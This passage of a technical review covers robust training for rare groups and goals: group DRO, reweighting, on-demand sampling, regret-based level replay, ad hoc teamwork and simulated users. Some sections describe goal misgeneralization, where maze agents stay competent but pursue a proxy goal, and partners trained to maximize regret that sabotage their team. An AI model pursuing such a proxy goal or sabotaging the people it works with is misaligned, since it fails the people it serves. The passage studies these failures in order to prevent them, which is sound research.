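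The form of the loss helps explain why the effect of weighting fades during training. Once a network classifies an example correctly, its loss is roughly $e^{-z}$, where $z$ measures how confident the network is. A weight of 256 changes this to $256\,e^{-z} \approx e^{-(z-5.5)}$, which is like lowering the confidence by 5.5. As training continues, $z$ keeps growing, so this fixed offset matters less and less. An L2 penalty stops the growth and restored part of the effect, whereas dropout, a regularizer that randomly switches off parts of the network, did neither. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of the fading.

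*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to weights that change during training, including those of group DRO. (ERM, empirical risk minimization, is the technical name for average-case training.) The argument is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than examples and a squared loss. Each training step moves the parameters by some combination of the training inputs. If no input is a combination of the others, exactly one setting of the parameters that such steps can reach fits every example perfectly. The weights affect how training reaches that setting, but not which setting it reaches. In an illustration with six images of handwritten digits (five zeros and a one), average-case training, reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

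Very wide neural networks behave almost like linear models, so the result carries over to them with a small error. A weak penalty doesn't change the result much. If the training loss can still fall below $\varepsilon$, the model's outputs differ from those of average-case training by an amount on the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The example weights matter only when the penalty is strong enough to make the model fit the training data noticeably worse.

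The theory assumes that networks are infinitely wide and trained indefinitely, which real networks are not. Group DRO's gain on Waterbirds with the usual settings shows that it does not always reach the same solution as average-case training. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping helps on easy tasks, but they cite two large benchmark studies in which robust methods rarely beat average-case training on realistic data.

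Weights may keep more of their effect in assistants, because developers usually fine-tune language models briefly. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, the most extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to lose their effect, while three or four passes are typical for that model. Weights also keep their influence where people with different hidden goals have acted alike, because the model has to compromise between them, as it does when it must give everyone the same number. The weights may still lose their effect when a model trains on recorded comparisons, because almost every prompt is unique and a large enough model can memorize contradictory judgments. In the experiment with cats and dogs, the weights' effect faded even after the researchers had flipped 5% of the labels.

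### Simpler methods that rival group DRO

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared the methods on the same three datasets and a fourth, CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments. They tried 50 combinations of settings for every method and ran each five times. Average worst-group accuracy across the four datasets was 73.5% for average-case training, 78.4% for group-balanced sampling, 78.8% for subsampling and 80.5% for group DRO.

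Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and the next best method scored 69.6%. On the other three datasets it averaged 81.3%, the same as group-balanced sampling and slightly less than subsampling. Subsampling uses very little data. On Waterbirds, it keeps 56 pictures from each of four groups, or 224 out of 4,795. It also needs little regularization, because it removes examples instead of reweighting them. Each pass took about a seventh of the time.

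Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is different because its shortcut is mild, since only about 7% of the pairs contain one of the negation words. Full balancing then does more harm by losing data than good by removing the shortcut, while group DRO can shift the weights only as far as the groups' losses require. If they are right, group DRO should have the advantage when a group is small but shares most of its needs with everyone else, as users with rare goals often do.

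Average-case training gave the most surprising results. Its worst-group accuracy was 79.7% on CelebA and 85.5% on Waterbirds, while Sagawa and colleagues had reported 47.8% and 63.7%. The most likely explanation is that Idrissi and colleagues searched more settings and chose the model that did best on the worst group of a validation set, a separate set of examples for comparing models. When they chose models by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for average-case training and 14.9 points for group DRO. Much of the protection therefore came from using group labels to choose the model. A developer with enough labels to measure accuracy on each group, but too few to train on, can still get that part of the protection.

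Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, propose a method that takes even less compute. It refits only the last layer of a network that has had ordinary average-case training, using a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. The premise is that ordinary training already teaches the network to recognize, say, a bird's shape as well as its background, and that only the last layer relies too heavily on the background. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but that the model remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Refitting the last layer also won't help an assistant serve a rare goal if training stopped before the network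 learned anything about that goal.

The standard benchmarks now show little difference between these methods. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) compares ten methods. Group DRO scored 90.6% on the worst group of Waterbirds and 89.3% on that of CelebA, while the best scores were 90.8% and 91.0%. Last-layer retraining scored 90.2% on the worst group of Waterbirds, with average accuracy of 97.0% against group DRO's 92.7%, but only 80.7% on the worst group of CelebA. One of the ten methods is the researchers' own, so the comparison is not neutral. It also puts average-case training on CelebA at 47.7%, far below what careful tuning achieved in 2021. Still, after six years of research, group DRO remains within two points of the best method on both datasets, and many newer methods for data without group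 labels first guess the groups and then apply group DRO.

### Collecting more data from the group that needs it

Weights can only redistribute attention among examples that somebody has already collected. A developer who can still collect data may do better to ask which group the next example should come from. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, worked out how many examples this takes. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a finite set of candidate models and $m$ the number of groups. With probability at least $1-\delta$, their algorithm finds a model, possibly one that randomizes among candidates, whose worst-group loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best that any single candidate achieves. The total number of examples it needs is on the order of

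$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{H}| + m\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Learning from one group takes about $\log|\mathcal{H}|/\varepsilon^2$ examples, and each further group adds relatively few when sampling on demand. The best earlier result, for collecting all the data in one batch, had $m\log|\mathcal{H}|$ in place of $\log|\mathcal{H}|$, where $m$ is the number of groups. With $\log|\mathcal{H}| = 10{,}000$, 100 groups and $\delta = 0.05$, the bounds are about $10{,}760/\varepsilon^2$ examples for sampling on demand and $1{,}000{,}760/\varepsilon^2$ for a single batch.

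The algorithm treats learning as a game in which one player picks the model and the other picks weights for the groups. The second player uses an exponential update like group DRO's, but the weights also determine which groups the next examples come from. Each model update takes one example, drawn from the groups according to their current weights. Each weight update takes one example from every group, but the algorithm can reuse those examples after the model changes, which keeps the total number of examples low.

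Going back for more data after every example would be slow. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, asked how many rounds of collection are necessary. An example based on one of their proofs shows why a few rounds help so much. Of 100 groups, 89 need 10 examples each, ten need 100 and one needs 1,000, but the developer doesn't know which is which. With three rounds, the developer can take 10 examples from every group, then 100 from each of the 11 groups that the model has not yet learned, and then 1,000 from the last one, for a total of 3,100. With two rounds, the smallest possible total is 11,000, which comes from taking 100 from every group and then 1,000 from the one that needs more. With one round, the developer has to take 1,000 from every group, or 100,000 in total.

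That example assumes some model is right about every group. Under this assumption, Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao prove that the number of rounds needed to reach the minimum amount of data grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Without it, they show that the number of rounds needed is at most roughly the square root of the number of groups. A company that recruits annotators in a few waves could therefore get much of the benefit, provided it can find more people from the groups the model does badly on.

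These bounds are too loose to predict how much data a large neural network needs. They also only compare the trained model with the best single model, which may still serve a group badly if groups want opposite things and the assistant cannot tell them apart.

### When a small group's examples are misleading

Giving a group more weight relies on its examples resembling the cases the model will handle later, and a small set of examples may not. Jo and colleagues tested this on CelebA, where the smallest group was blond men, by training on blond men without glasses and testing on blond men with glasses. Worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8% for group DRO and from 80.7% to 50.3% for last-layer retraining. Something similar could happen to an assistant. If a company's few comparisons from blind users all concern recipes, extra weight may teach the assistant to avoid tables only in recipes.

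Their remedy is to train against plausible variations of each example as well as the example itself. The network's last layer receives an internal representation $z(x)$ of each input $x$. The method moves this representation a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, and then trains on the moved version:

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g\, \mathbb{E}_g\left[\max_{\|z' - z(x)\| \le \varepsilon_g} \ell(z', y)\right], \qquad \varepsilon_g = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

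Here $\mathbb{E}_g$ is the average over group $g$, $\ell$ is the loss and $y$ is the correct answer. The permitted distance $\varepsilon_g$ is larger for small groups, because a few examples are less likely to be representative. In CelebA, a picture of a blond man can move about seven times as far as a picture from the largest group. This change raised worst-group accuracy on blond men with glasses from 59.8% to 72.1%. When the training and test groups matched, the method did about as well as group DRO on these datasets.

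Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, combined the same two kinds of protection in a different way. Their method moves the input data itself and penalizes distance instead of limiting it. The task was to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, with groups defined by race and income. They trained on data in which every level of education was equally common and tested on data with the natural mix. Worst-group accuracy was 8% for average-case training, 56% for group DRO and 61% for their method. The last two figures vary by about 4 and 6 points between runs, so the difference is only weak evidence that their method is better. The gap was wider when they varied the share of highly educated people in the test data from 10% to 90%, with group DRO scoring about 40–45% and their method 60–63%.

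In both studies the researchers created the mismatch themselves. The results show how badly group DRO can fail when a small group's data are misleading, but not how often real data are misleading in this way.

### The conditions the methods rely on

All the methods that adjust groups directly require a group label for each training example, but the groups don't have to be exactly right. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender labels in CelebA with labels for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which split the data into 64 groups. Group DRO still scored 78.9% on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for average-case training. But somebody had to know that an attribute related to gender mattered. Later methods were designed to work without group labels.

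Group DRO also needs correct labels. A group's loss can be high because the model serves it badly or because its examples are mislabeled. Group DRO adds weight in both cases, so a group with noisy labels can end up with nearly all the weight. Even Waterbirds labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. When Jo and colleagues corrected the labels, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%, a gain larger than the gap between most of the leading methods.

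Finally, losses have to be comparable across groups. In the worked example with losses of 0.2 and 0.9, group DRO gave the second group two thirds of the weight. Suppose the lowest achievable losses are 0.05 for the first group and 0.85 for the second, perhaps because the second group's requests are inherently ambiguous. The first group is then 0.15 above its best and the second only 0.05, so the first has more to gain from extra weight. Classification with clean labels largely avoids this problem, because the lowest achievable loss is close to zero for every group, so a high loss means the model could do better. The lowest achievable loss may not be close to zero for an assistant that must guess a hidden goal, or for a reward model trained on people's conflicting choices.

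## Choosing which goals and partners to train on

Group DRO works poorly when some groups can never reach a low loss, because it keeps adding weight to them even after their loss can't fall any further. Using regret instead avoids this in principle, because regret is the gap between what a learner achieves and the best it could have achieved. In a simulator, a developer can also generate new cases with high regret as well as reweighting existing ones. Researchers have tried this with agents that search mazes and agents that cook alongside unfamiliar partners. For an assistant, the developer would have to resample goals, which the assistant cannot see.

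### Resampling by regret

Agents in simulators usually train on situations, called levels, that are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. This practice is called domain randomization.

Prioritized level replay makes a rare level come up more often if the agent does badly on it. In the version that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, the training program repeats these steps:

1. It draws new levels from the fixed distribution and lets the current agent attempt them, without training on the attempts.
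2. It estimates the agent's regret on each level and keeps the levels with the highest estimates in a buffer, which holds 4,096.
3. It trains the agent on levels from the buffer, favouring those with the highest regret, and updates their estimates.

Once the agent masters a level, its regret falls and a harder level replaces it. A rare level that the agent keeps failing can stay in the buffer and be replayed many times after being sampled only once.

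Replay can only repeat levels that the program has already drawn. A second method, ACCEL, also edits them. After each round of training, it makes a dozen small random changes, such as adding a wall or moving the starting point, to the levels it has just used. It keeps the new versions if the agent's regret on them is high. ACCEL can therefore produce many similar levels from one rare level.

Both methods have to estimate regret because the best achievable return is usually unknown. The standard estimate is the highest return the agent has ever obtained on that level minus its current average return there.

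### Two theorems about learning the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues wanted to prevent goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In their running example, a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Going to the corner then earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese, so training may produce a mouse that runs to the corner wherever the cheese is.

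Let $R$ be the true goal, $\tilde R$ a proxy goal such as reaching the corner, and $\theta$ a level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for $\tilde R$ is also optimal for $R$. It is $C$-distinguishing if some policy optimal for $\tilde R$ falls more than $C$ short of the best return under $R$. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing, because a mouse could go to the corner and stay there without getting the cheese. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

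The first theorem concerns average-case training that ends within $\varepsilon$ of the best mean return, with returns scaled to run from 0 to 1. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy meets that standard and yet pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, where its return under the true goal satisfies

$$V^R(\pi; \Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi'; \Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \beta C$$

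Here $\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}$ is the distribution of levels in deployment. If distinguishing levels make up 1% of levels in training and 90% in deployment, and $C$ is 0.8, a policy within 0.01 of the best training average can lose more than 0.72 in deployment. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training produces it depends on which policies the network learns most easily.

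The second theorem replaces the average with minimax regret, where the agent minimizes its regret under whichever distribution of levels makes that regret largest. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum satisfies

$$V^R(\pi; \Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi'; \Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \varepsilon$$

for every deployment distribution, however rare its levels were in training. The proof is short. The policy sees the level, so a single policy could do the best thing in each one, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of zero has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, and so on every mixture of levels. The converse also holds: a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every distribution must be within $\varepsilon$ of minimax regret. If the program that picks levels finds only approximately the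 worst ones, the guarantee weakens in proportion to its error.

### Cheese, dishes and keys

The experiments use three kinds of maze on a 13-by-13 grid. In the first, the cheese is in the top-left corner in ordinary levels and anywhere in distinguishing ones. The second adds a dish, which ends the episode when the mouse touches it. The dish is on the same square as the cheese in ordinary levels and on a different square in distinguishing ones. In the third, Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Ordinary levels have three keys and ten chests, so it makes sense to collect every key. Distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests, so a mouse that has learned to collect keys as a goal wastes time on keys it can't use.

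Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels. At the lowest share, domain randomization in the two cheese worlds would cover about 1.6 million mazes, about 16 of them distinguishing.

With domain randomization, agents learned the right goal only when distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner world and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in the dish world. Below those shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels. On distinguishing levels they reached the corner, took the dish or hoarded keys, so they were competent but had learned the wrong goal. Much longer training in the dish world helped only slightly, which fits what Gu and colleagues found when their language models neglected rare biographies.

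Every regret-based method worked in the corner world when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with a smaller share. This is because, in most conditions, their buffers contained a much higher share of distinguishing levels than the underlying distribution did. The best combination was ACCEL with exact regret, which a program computed by solving each maze. It worked in all three worlds even when the share was 0.001%. The main experiments restricted ACCEL to edits that could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. In a further test, allowing edits that could do so prevented misgeneralization even when the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels.

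Regret-based training used the same number of steps for learning but took about twice as long, 80 minutes against 40 in the cheese worlds, because the program also had to try out candidate levels. Maps of the corner world also showed that some of the trained agents still missed the cheese in particular positions.

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it had to estimate regret from the agent's own best attempts. With only three chests in a maze, the agent seldom opened them quickly by chance, so its best attempt was well below what was possible. If the best achievable return on a level is 2.5, the agent's record is 1.2 and its current average is 1.1, the true regret is 1.4 but the estimate is 0.1, so the program discards the level as mastered. ACCEL then filled its buffer with edited copies of the wrong levels, which made it more vulnerable to the error than plain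 replay. The exact solver avoided the error by checking 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect keys and chests, which is feasible only in a very small world.

This failure matters particularly for rare goals, because an assistant's record is low on a goal it has never served well, and that is where this estimator is most likely to miss the neglect it is meant to detect. The developer of a simulated assistance game knows each goal, so they can train a separate assistant that sees it to find out what return is possible. But that comparison has its own problems when the real assistant cannot see the goal.

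### Training with difficult partners

An assistant has to cope with unfamiliar people as well as unfamiliar tasks. Research on ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent cooperates with partners it has not met before, addresses part of this problem. Much of it uses versions of the video game Overcooked, in which two players share a small kitchen and score by delivering soups. An agent that trains only with copies of itself tends to learn one routine. It may use a single pot and wait there while its human partner fills another.

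Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents with a more varied set of partners. They first trained five partners with a bonus for the entropy, or unpredictability, of the average of all five policies. A partner earned a larger bonus by choosing actions that were unusual in the group. The researchers saved beginner, middle and final versions of each partner, then trained a new agent with all 15.

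The new agent met difficult partners more often. The program ranked the partners from 1 (the agent's highest score) to 15 (its lowest) and drew each with a probability proportional to the cube of its rank. The hardest partner came up 23% of the time, compared with 7% under uniform sampling, and the easiest about once in 14,400 draws. In tests with a simulated human, the method beat five alternatives in all five kitchens. Removing either the entropy bonus or the ranking made it perform worse.

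Zhao and colleagues also recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to play with the agents. Averaged over the five kitchens, their agent outscored agents from four other methods and did about as well as two humans playing together. They reused scores for two of those methods from an earlier study with the same procedure, so they did not randomly assign players across all the agents.

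Their ranking used raw scores, so it could not tell a partner the agent had neglected from one with whom nobody could score well. A beginner who wanders around the kitchen would rank as difficult however well the agent adapted. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, compared the two ways of choosing partners directly. One version of their method shifts training toward the partners with whom the agent scores lowest:

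$$\max_\pi \min_\beta \sum_\sigma \beta(\sigma)\, U(\pi, \sigma)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a scenario, such as a game with one particular partner, $U$ is the agent's expected score, and $\beta$ is now a set of probabilities over scenarios. This is group DRO with partners as the groups. The other version minimizes the largest regret. Both versions alternate between improving the agent and moving probability toward the worst scenarios. In the cooking experiments, both kept a 5% chance of drawing a scenario at random to keep every estimate up to date.

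Training on the scenarios with the lowest scores can waste effort on hopeless ones. If a partner blocks the only stove, every policy scores zero with them, and training concentrates on that partner for no benefit. Training on the scenarios with the highest regret avoids this problem, because regret is zero when no policy can do better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw the same problem with low scores in their mazes, some of which wall the cheese off completely. Agents trained on the levels with the lowest return did not become competent at any level.

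The argument against using regret is that it takes a lot of computation to calculate. In each kitchen, the agent could play with any of ten training partners or with a copy of itself. Villin and colleagues used 10 million training steps to estimate the best achievable score in each of these 11 scenarios, or 110 million in total, while training the agent itself took at most 40 million. They argue that low scores are a safe guide to what to train on if every partner is reasonable enough that the agent's actions always make some difference.

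Some partners put most weight on their own reward and others on everyone's, and some weighted losses more heavily than others did. The agent was not told which partner it had. The table gives average scores over two kitchens, where each soup was worth 20 points to both players. The new partners came from a second set of ten, trained in the same way from a different random seed.

| Partners chosen by | Training partners: average | Training partners: worst | New partners: average | New partners: worst | New partners: largest regret |
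|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 266.9 | 225.3 | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Largest regret | 232.0 | 144.3 | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
| Uniform sampling | 209.7 | 96.8 | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |

Both versions beat uniform sampling on every measure, including the average over training partners, which uniform sampling is supposed to maximize. Uniform training had therefore stopped well short of the best average it could reach. In one kitchen it made almost no progress with at least one partner. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing mix of partners worked like a curriculum and sped up learning. If so, part of the advantage might disappear with longer training. They also suspect that rough estimates of the best achievable scores hurt the regret version's performance.

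Most of the protection did not extend to new partners. With them, the worst score under lowest-score training fell from 225.3 to 66.0, still about twice the figure for uniform sampling. The experiment was small, with ten policies in each set of partners and three training runs per method.

A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows more clearly how worst-case training can lower the average score. In each of three rounds, two players each cooperate or defect. Each player gets 4 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. The training partners followed nine simple strategies, including one that always defected. Uniform sampling gave an average score of 8.54 with these partners and a worst score of 2.00. Lowest-score training raised the worst score to 3.00 but lowered the average to 7.69.

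The agent had learned to defect nearly all the time, which is the best reply to a partner who always defects. Because training had concentrated on that partner, the agent never learned how to respond to one who cooperates. Its largest regret was 9.00, compared with 5.50 for a player who acted at random. This matches the result when two constant defectors meet, since each earns 3 over three rounds but could have earned 12. Regret-based training produced a more balanced player, with an average score of 8.23, a worst score of 2.26 and a largest regret of 3.79.

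Oddly, the constant defector scored higher on average than the uniformly trained agent (8.34 versus 8.07) with 512 new partners whose strategies were close to the training ones. Villin and colleagues prove that if every new scenario lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a training scenario, the worst score can drop by at most $\varepsilon T^2 \rho_{\max}/2$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $\rho_{\max}$ the largest payoff. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $T = 3$ and $\rho_{\max} = 5$, the bound allows a drop of 11.25 from a worst score of 3.00, so it guarantees nothing here, although the measured worst score did not drop at all.

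### Inventing partners without inventing saboteurs

A fixed set of partners may leave out the kind of person the agent will fail to help. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) generates new partners during training. It trains a partner to maximize the agent's regret, adds that partner to a growing collection, trains the agent on the whole collection, and repeats.

Without safeguards, maximizing regret produces partners that sabotage the team. In one of their examples, a partner can play X, which earns the team 5 whatever the agent does, or Y, which earns 1 if the agent plays A and nothing if it plays B. Regret is always zero under X and $1-p$ under Y, where $p$ is the chance that the agent plays A. A regret-maximizing partner therefore plays Y, even though the team would earn more under X whatever the agent does.

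Wang and colleagues counter this by also rewarding the partner for how well it can do with its ideal teammate, weighted by a number $\lambda$. In the example, X now scores $5\lambda$ and Y scores $(1-p) + \lambda$, so any $\lambda$ above 0.25 makes the partner choose X. They prove that the partner's return with its ideal teammate is at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1} R_{\max} + \frac{1}{\lambda+1} R_{\min}$$

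where $R_{\max}$ is the highest return that any partner can reach with its ideal teammate and $R_{\min}$ is the lowest that any partner can reach with the current agent. If these are 100 and 0, a weight of 1 guarantees a return of 50 and a weight of 3 guarantees 75.

A partner could still cooperate perfectly with its ideal teammate and give up as soon as anyone does something that teammate wouldn't. ROTATE therefore measures both regret and competence from all the situations that arise in training, not only from the start of the game. In a five-round test game, either player could end play at a small loss to both. Partners trained on regret measured from the start of the game almost always ended play in over a third of possible situations, while ROTATE's partners almost never did.

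ROTATE had the highest average score on five of six cooperative tasks, each with 9 to 13 unfamiliar partners. Several margins were narrow. In an apple-gathering task, it collected 89.5% of the apples, against 85.8% for the next best method. In the kitchen where it scored lowest, it got 83.2, against 75.3 for the runner-up.

One of the methods it beat trains partners to make the team's return as low as possible. The agent trained with those partners collected 19% of the apples and came last in a kitchen where neither player can make soup alone. Choosing partners by low scores worked best for Villin and colleagues, but they chose from a fixed set of reasonable partners. A program free to invent partners can minimize the score by inventing useless ones. Training with score-minimizing partners did best of all in only one kitchen, where each player has everything needed to work alone, so a useless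 partner does little harm.

The partners in these studies differ in their habits, but the agent's objective stays the same. In Overcooked, for example, everyone scores by delivering soup. Villin and colleagues come closest to modelling people who want different things, but they score the agent on its own reward, so a partner's preferences affect only how that partner behaves. In an assistance game, the partner's goal also determines whether the agent succeeds. These experiments therefore provide good evidence about unusual ways of working, but much less about unusual goals.

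### When the agent cannot see the goal

The guarantee for minimax regret relied on one policy being able to do the best thing in every level. That is possible for a mouse that can see where the cheese is, but may not be for an assistant that cannot see what the person wants.

The robot in the earlier example can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, for a population in which 95% want only staples and 5% want only paperclips. If it has no evidence about which kind of person it is serving, making 90 staples gives a regret of 0 for people who want staples and 90 for people who want paperclips. The mixed batch gives a regret of 40 for each group, and no other choice, even a random one, has a lower maximum regret, so minimax regret selects the mixed batch. Compared with making 90 staples, this gives people who want paperclips 50 useful items instead of 0 and people who want staples 50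 instead of 90, and the average falls from 85.5 to 50.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their second theorem to agents that cannot see everything. The guaranteed shortfall grows from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + g$, where

$$g = \min_\pi \max_\Lambda G(\pi; \Lambda) - \min_\pi G(\pi; \Lambda_{\text{deploy}})$$

The first term is the smallest worst-case regret any policy can achieve, and the second is the smallest average regret any policy can achieve in deployment. In the robot's case, the first is 40. The second is 4.5, because always making staples leaves each of the 5% who want paperclips 90 items short. The difference is 35.5, which is exactly how much the average falls.

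The size of this loss depends on how much people reveal about their goals. If everyone starts by making two of whatever they want, a robot that can interpret this has almost no unavoidable regret, so $g$ is close to zero and the original guarantee nearly holds. Minimax regret therefore works well when users give clear evidence of a rare goal but the assistant has never learned to interpret it. It works much less well when users give no such evidence, because it then improves one group's results by worsening another's.

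Unavoidable regret also misdirects the sampling. Suppose two goals look identical until the end of a task, so the best any assistant can do is a regret of 40 on each. A third goal is rare but easy to recognize, and the assistant has a regret of 20 on it only because it has had little practice. A sampler that favors high-regret goals fills its buffer with the first two, where practice can't reduce regret. Regret on the third stays at 20, and the objective doesn't reward lowering it, because the worst-case regret is already at its minimum of 40.

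Limiting the choice to competent partners or achievable goals does not solve this. Wang and colleagues describe a task in which two players each grab one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if they grab different ones. One partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second. Both are competent, but no agent can avoid regret with both. ROTATE therefore draws evenly from its collection of past partners instead of favouring the hardest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a refined rule that keeps reducing regret elsewhere once worst-case regret can fall no further. They also mention methods that choose levels by how learnable they are, which researchers had not yet tested against goal misgeneralization.

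The usual regret estimate would make matters worse. It compares the agent's average return with its best attempt so far, which on an ambiguous task may have been a lucky guess. If an assistant once guessed correctly that a user wanted paperclips, the estimate would treat 90 useful items as achievable from then on and count every sensible hedge as a failure. Comparing the agent with an assistant that was trained with the goal visible would be unfair in the same way. A fairer standard would be the best return available to an assistant with the same evidence, averaged over all the goals that fit that evidence, but calculating this amounts to solving the assistance game.

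Resampling also changes what the assistant believes before it sees any evidence. In the earlier example, people with a rare goal do something telling 90% of the time, and everyone else does it 30% of the time. Only 1% of people have the goal, but resampling has raised its share of training to 20%. After two telling actions, the assistant puts the odds at 9 to 4 in favour of the rare goal and acts on it. Among 10,000 real users, 81 of the 100 with the rare goal would produce that evidence, but so would 891 of the others, whom the assistant would serve wrongly. This problem doesn't arise for a mouse that can see the cheese, because seeing many unusual mazes doesn't make it doubt where the cheese is.

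An assistant that calculates an explicit probability for each goal could avoid this. It could learn to recognize and serve goals by training on the resampled set, then take into account how common each goal really is when deciding what a particular user wants. A network that goes straight from observations to actions has no separate prior to correct, so a developer might instead resample heavily at first and finish training on the natural mixture, though none of these studies tested such a schedule.

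### Rewards and reach

The maze results depend on two more assumptions. One is that the reward is correct in rare levels, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge is often untrue in practice. The reward can be correct in a simulated assistance game, because the developer who samples a house plan or a set of software tests can check the result against it. A reward model trained mostly on common requests may be least accurate on rare ones.

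The program also has to be able to find the rare levels. Replay can only reuse a level that has been drawn at least once, and its performance declined as distinguishing levels became rarer. If a company's simulated users never include a maize farmer who writes in Hausa, replay can't produce one. Edits can create levels that were never drawn, as they did when the training distribution contained no distinguishing mazes, but someone had to write an edit that moved the cheese.

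The developer has to limit the search to goals that somebody might really have, and to simulate how a person with such a goal would act. In the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, nearly all the possible arrangements of blocks are random clutter that nobody would want. These arrangements would probably have the highest regret, because an assistant can't predict the next block of a structure with no walls or roof. A sampler whose edits can reach any arrangement would therefore tend to train the assistant on clutter and neglect unusual but sensible houses.

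## Simulated users for language-model assistants

To train a chatbot more often on rare goals, a developer needs conversations with users who have those goals. Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the user. They can give that model any goal and personality as often as they like, which makes resampling easy. Whether this helps real users depends on how closely the simulated ones resemble them.

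### How a training run works

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained small assistants with several kinds of simulated user and kept everything else the same. A run repeats these steps:

1. The training program draws an intent, which is a short description of what someone wanted, such as a more concise version of a text. The intents come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots.
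2. In one version, the program also draws a persona at random, such as an impatient user who expects fast answers.
3. The simulated user reads the intent and any persona, then talks with the assistant for up to five rounds.
4. Two other language models act as judges. They read the intent and the conversation, and each gives the assistant a score from 0 to 10.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to earn higher average scores.

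The assistant never sees the intent, so this is an assistance game in which the intent is the hidden goal $\theta$. Resampling would change the probabilities in the first two steps and could leave the other steps unchanged.

### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated customers on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer service agents for an airline and a shop. The same agent served both groups. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

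The simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. Short messages made up 29.0% of people's messages but 1.0% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o used polite language in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Simulated customers tended to give all their details at once. When the agent made a mistake, they were more likely than people to try another approach and less likely to complain. An assistant trained with such customers gets little practice at drawing out what someone wants, and people with unusual goals may need that help most.

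A simulated user can also represent some groups worse than others. *Lost in Simulation*, which found the dialect gap described earlier, recruited about 40 people for most of its groups in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person tried four of 18 shopping tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The researchers sorted the tasks into six levels by how often the agent succeeded with a simulated customer. Their calibration error is the average gap, across levels, between the agent's success rate with the simulated customer and its success rate with people. The table shows the American results for speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

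| Age | Success, SAE (%) | Success, AAVE (%) | Calibration error, SAE | Calibration error, AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2 | 41.0 | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2 | 39.9 | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1 | 33.4 | 14.5 | 20.5 |

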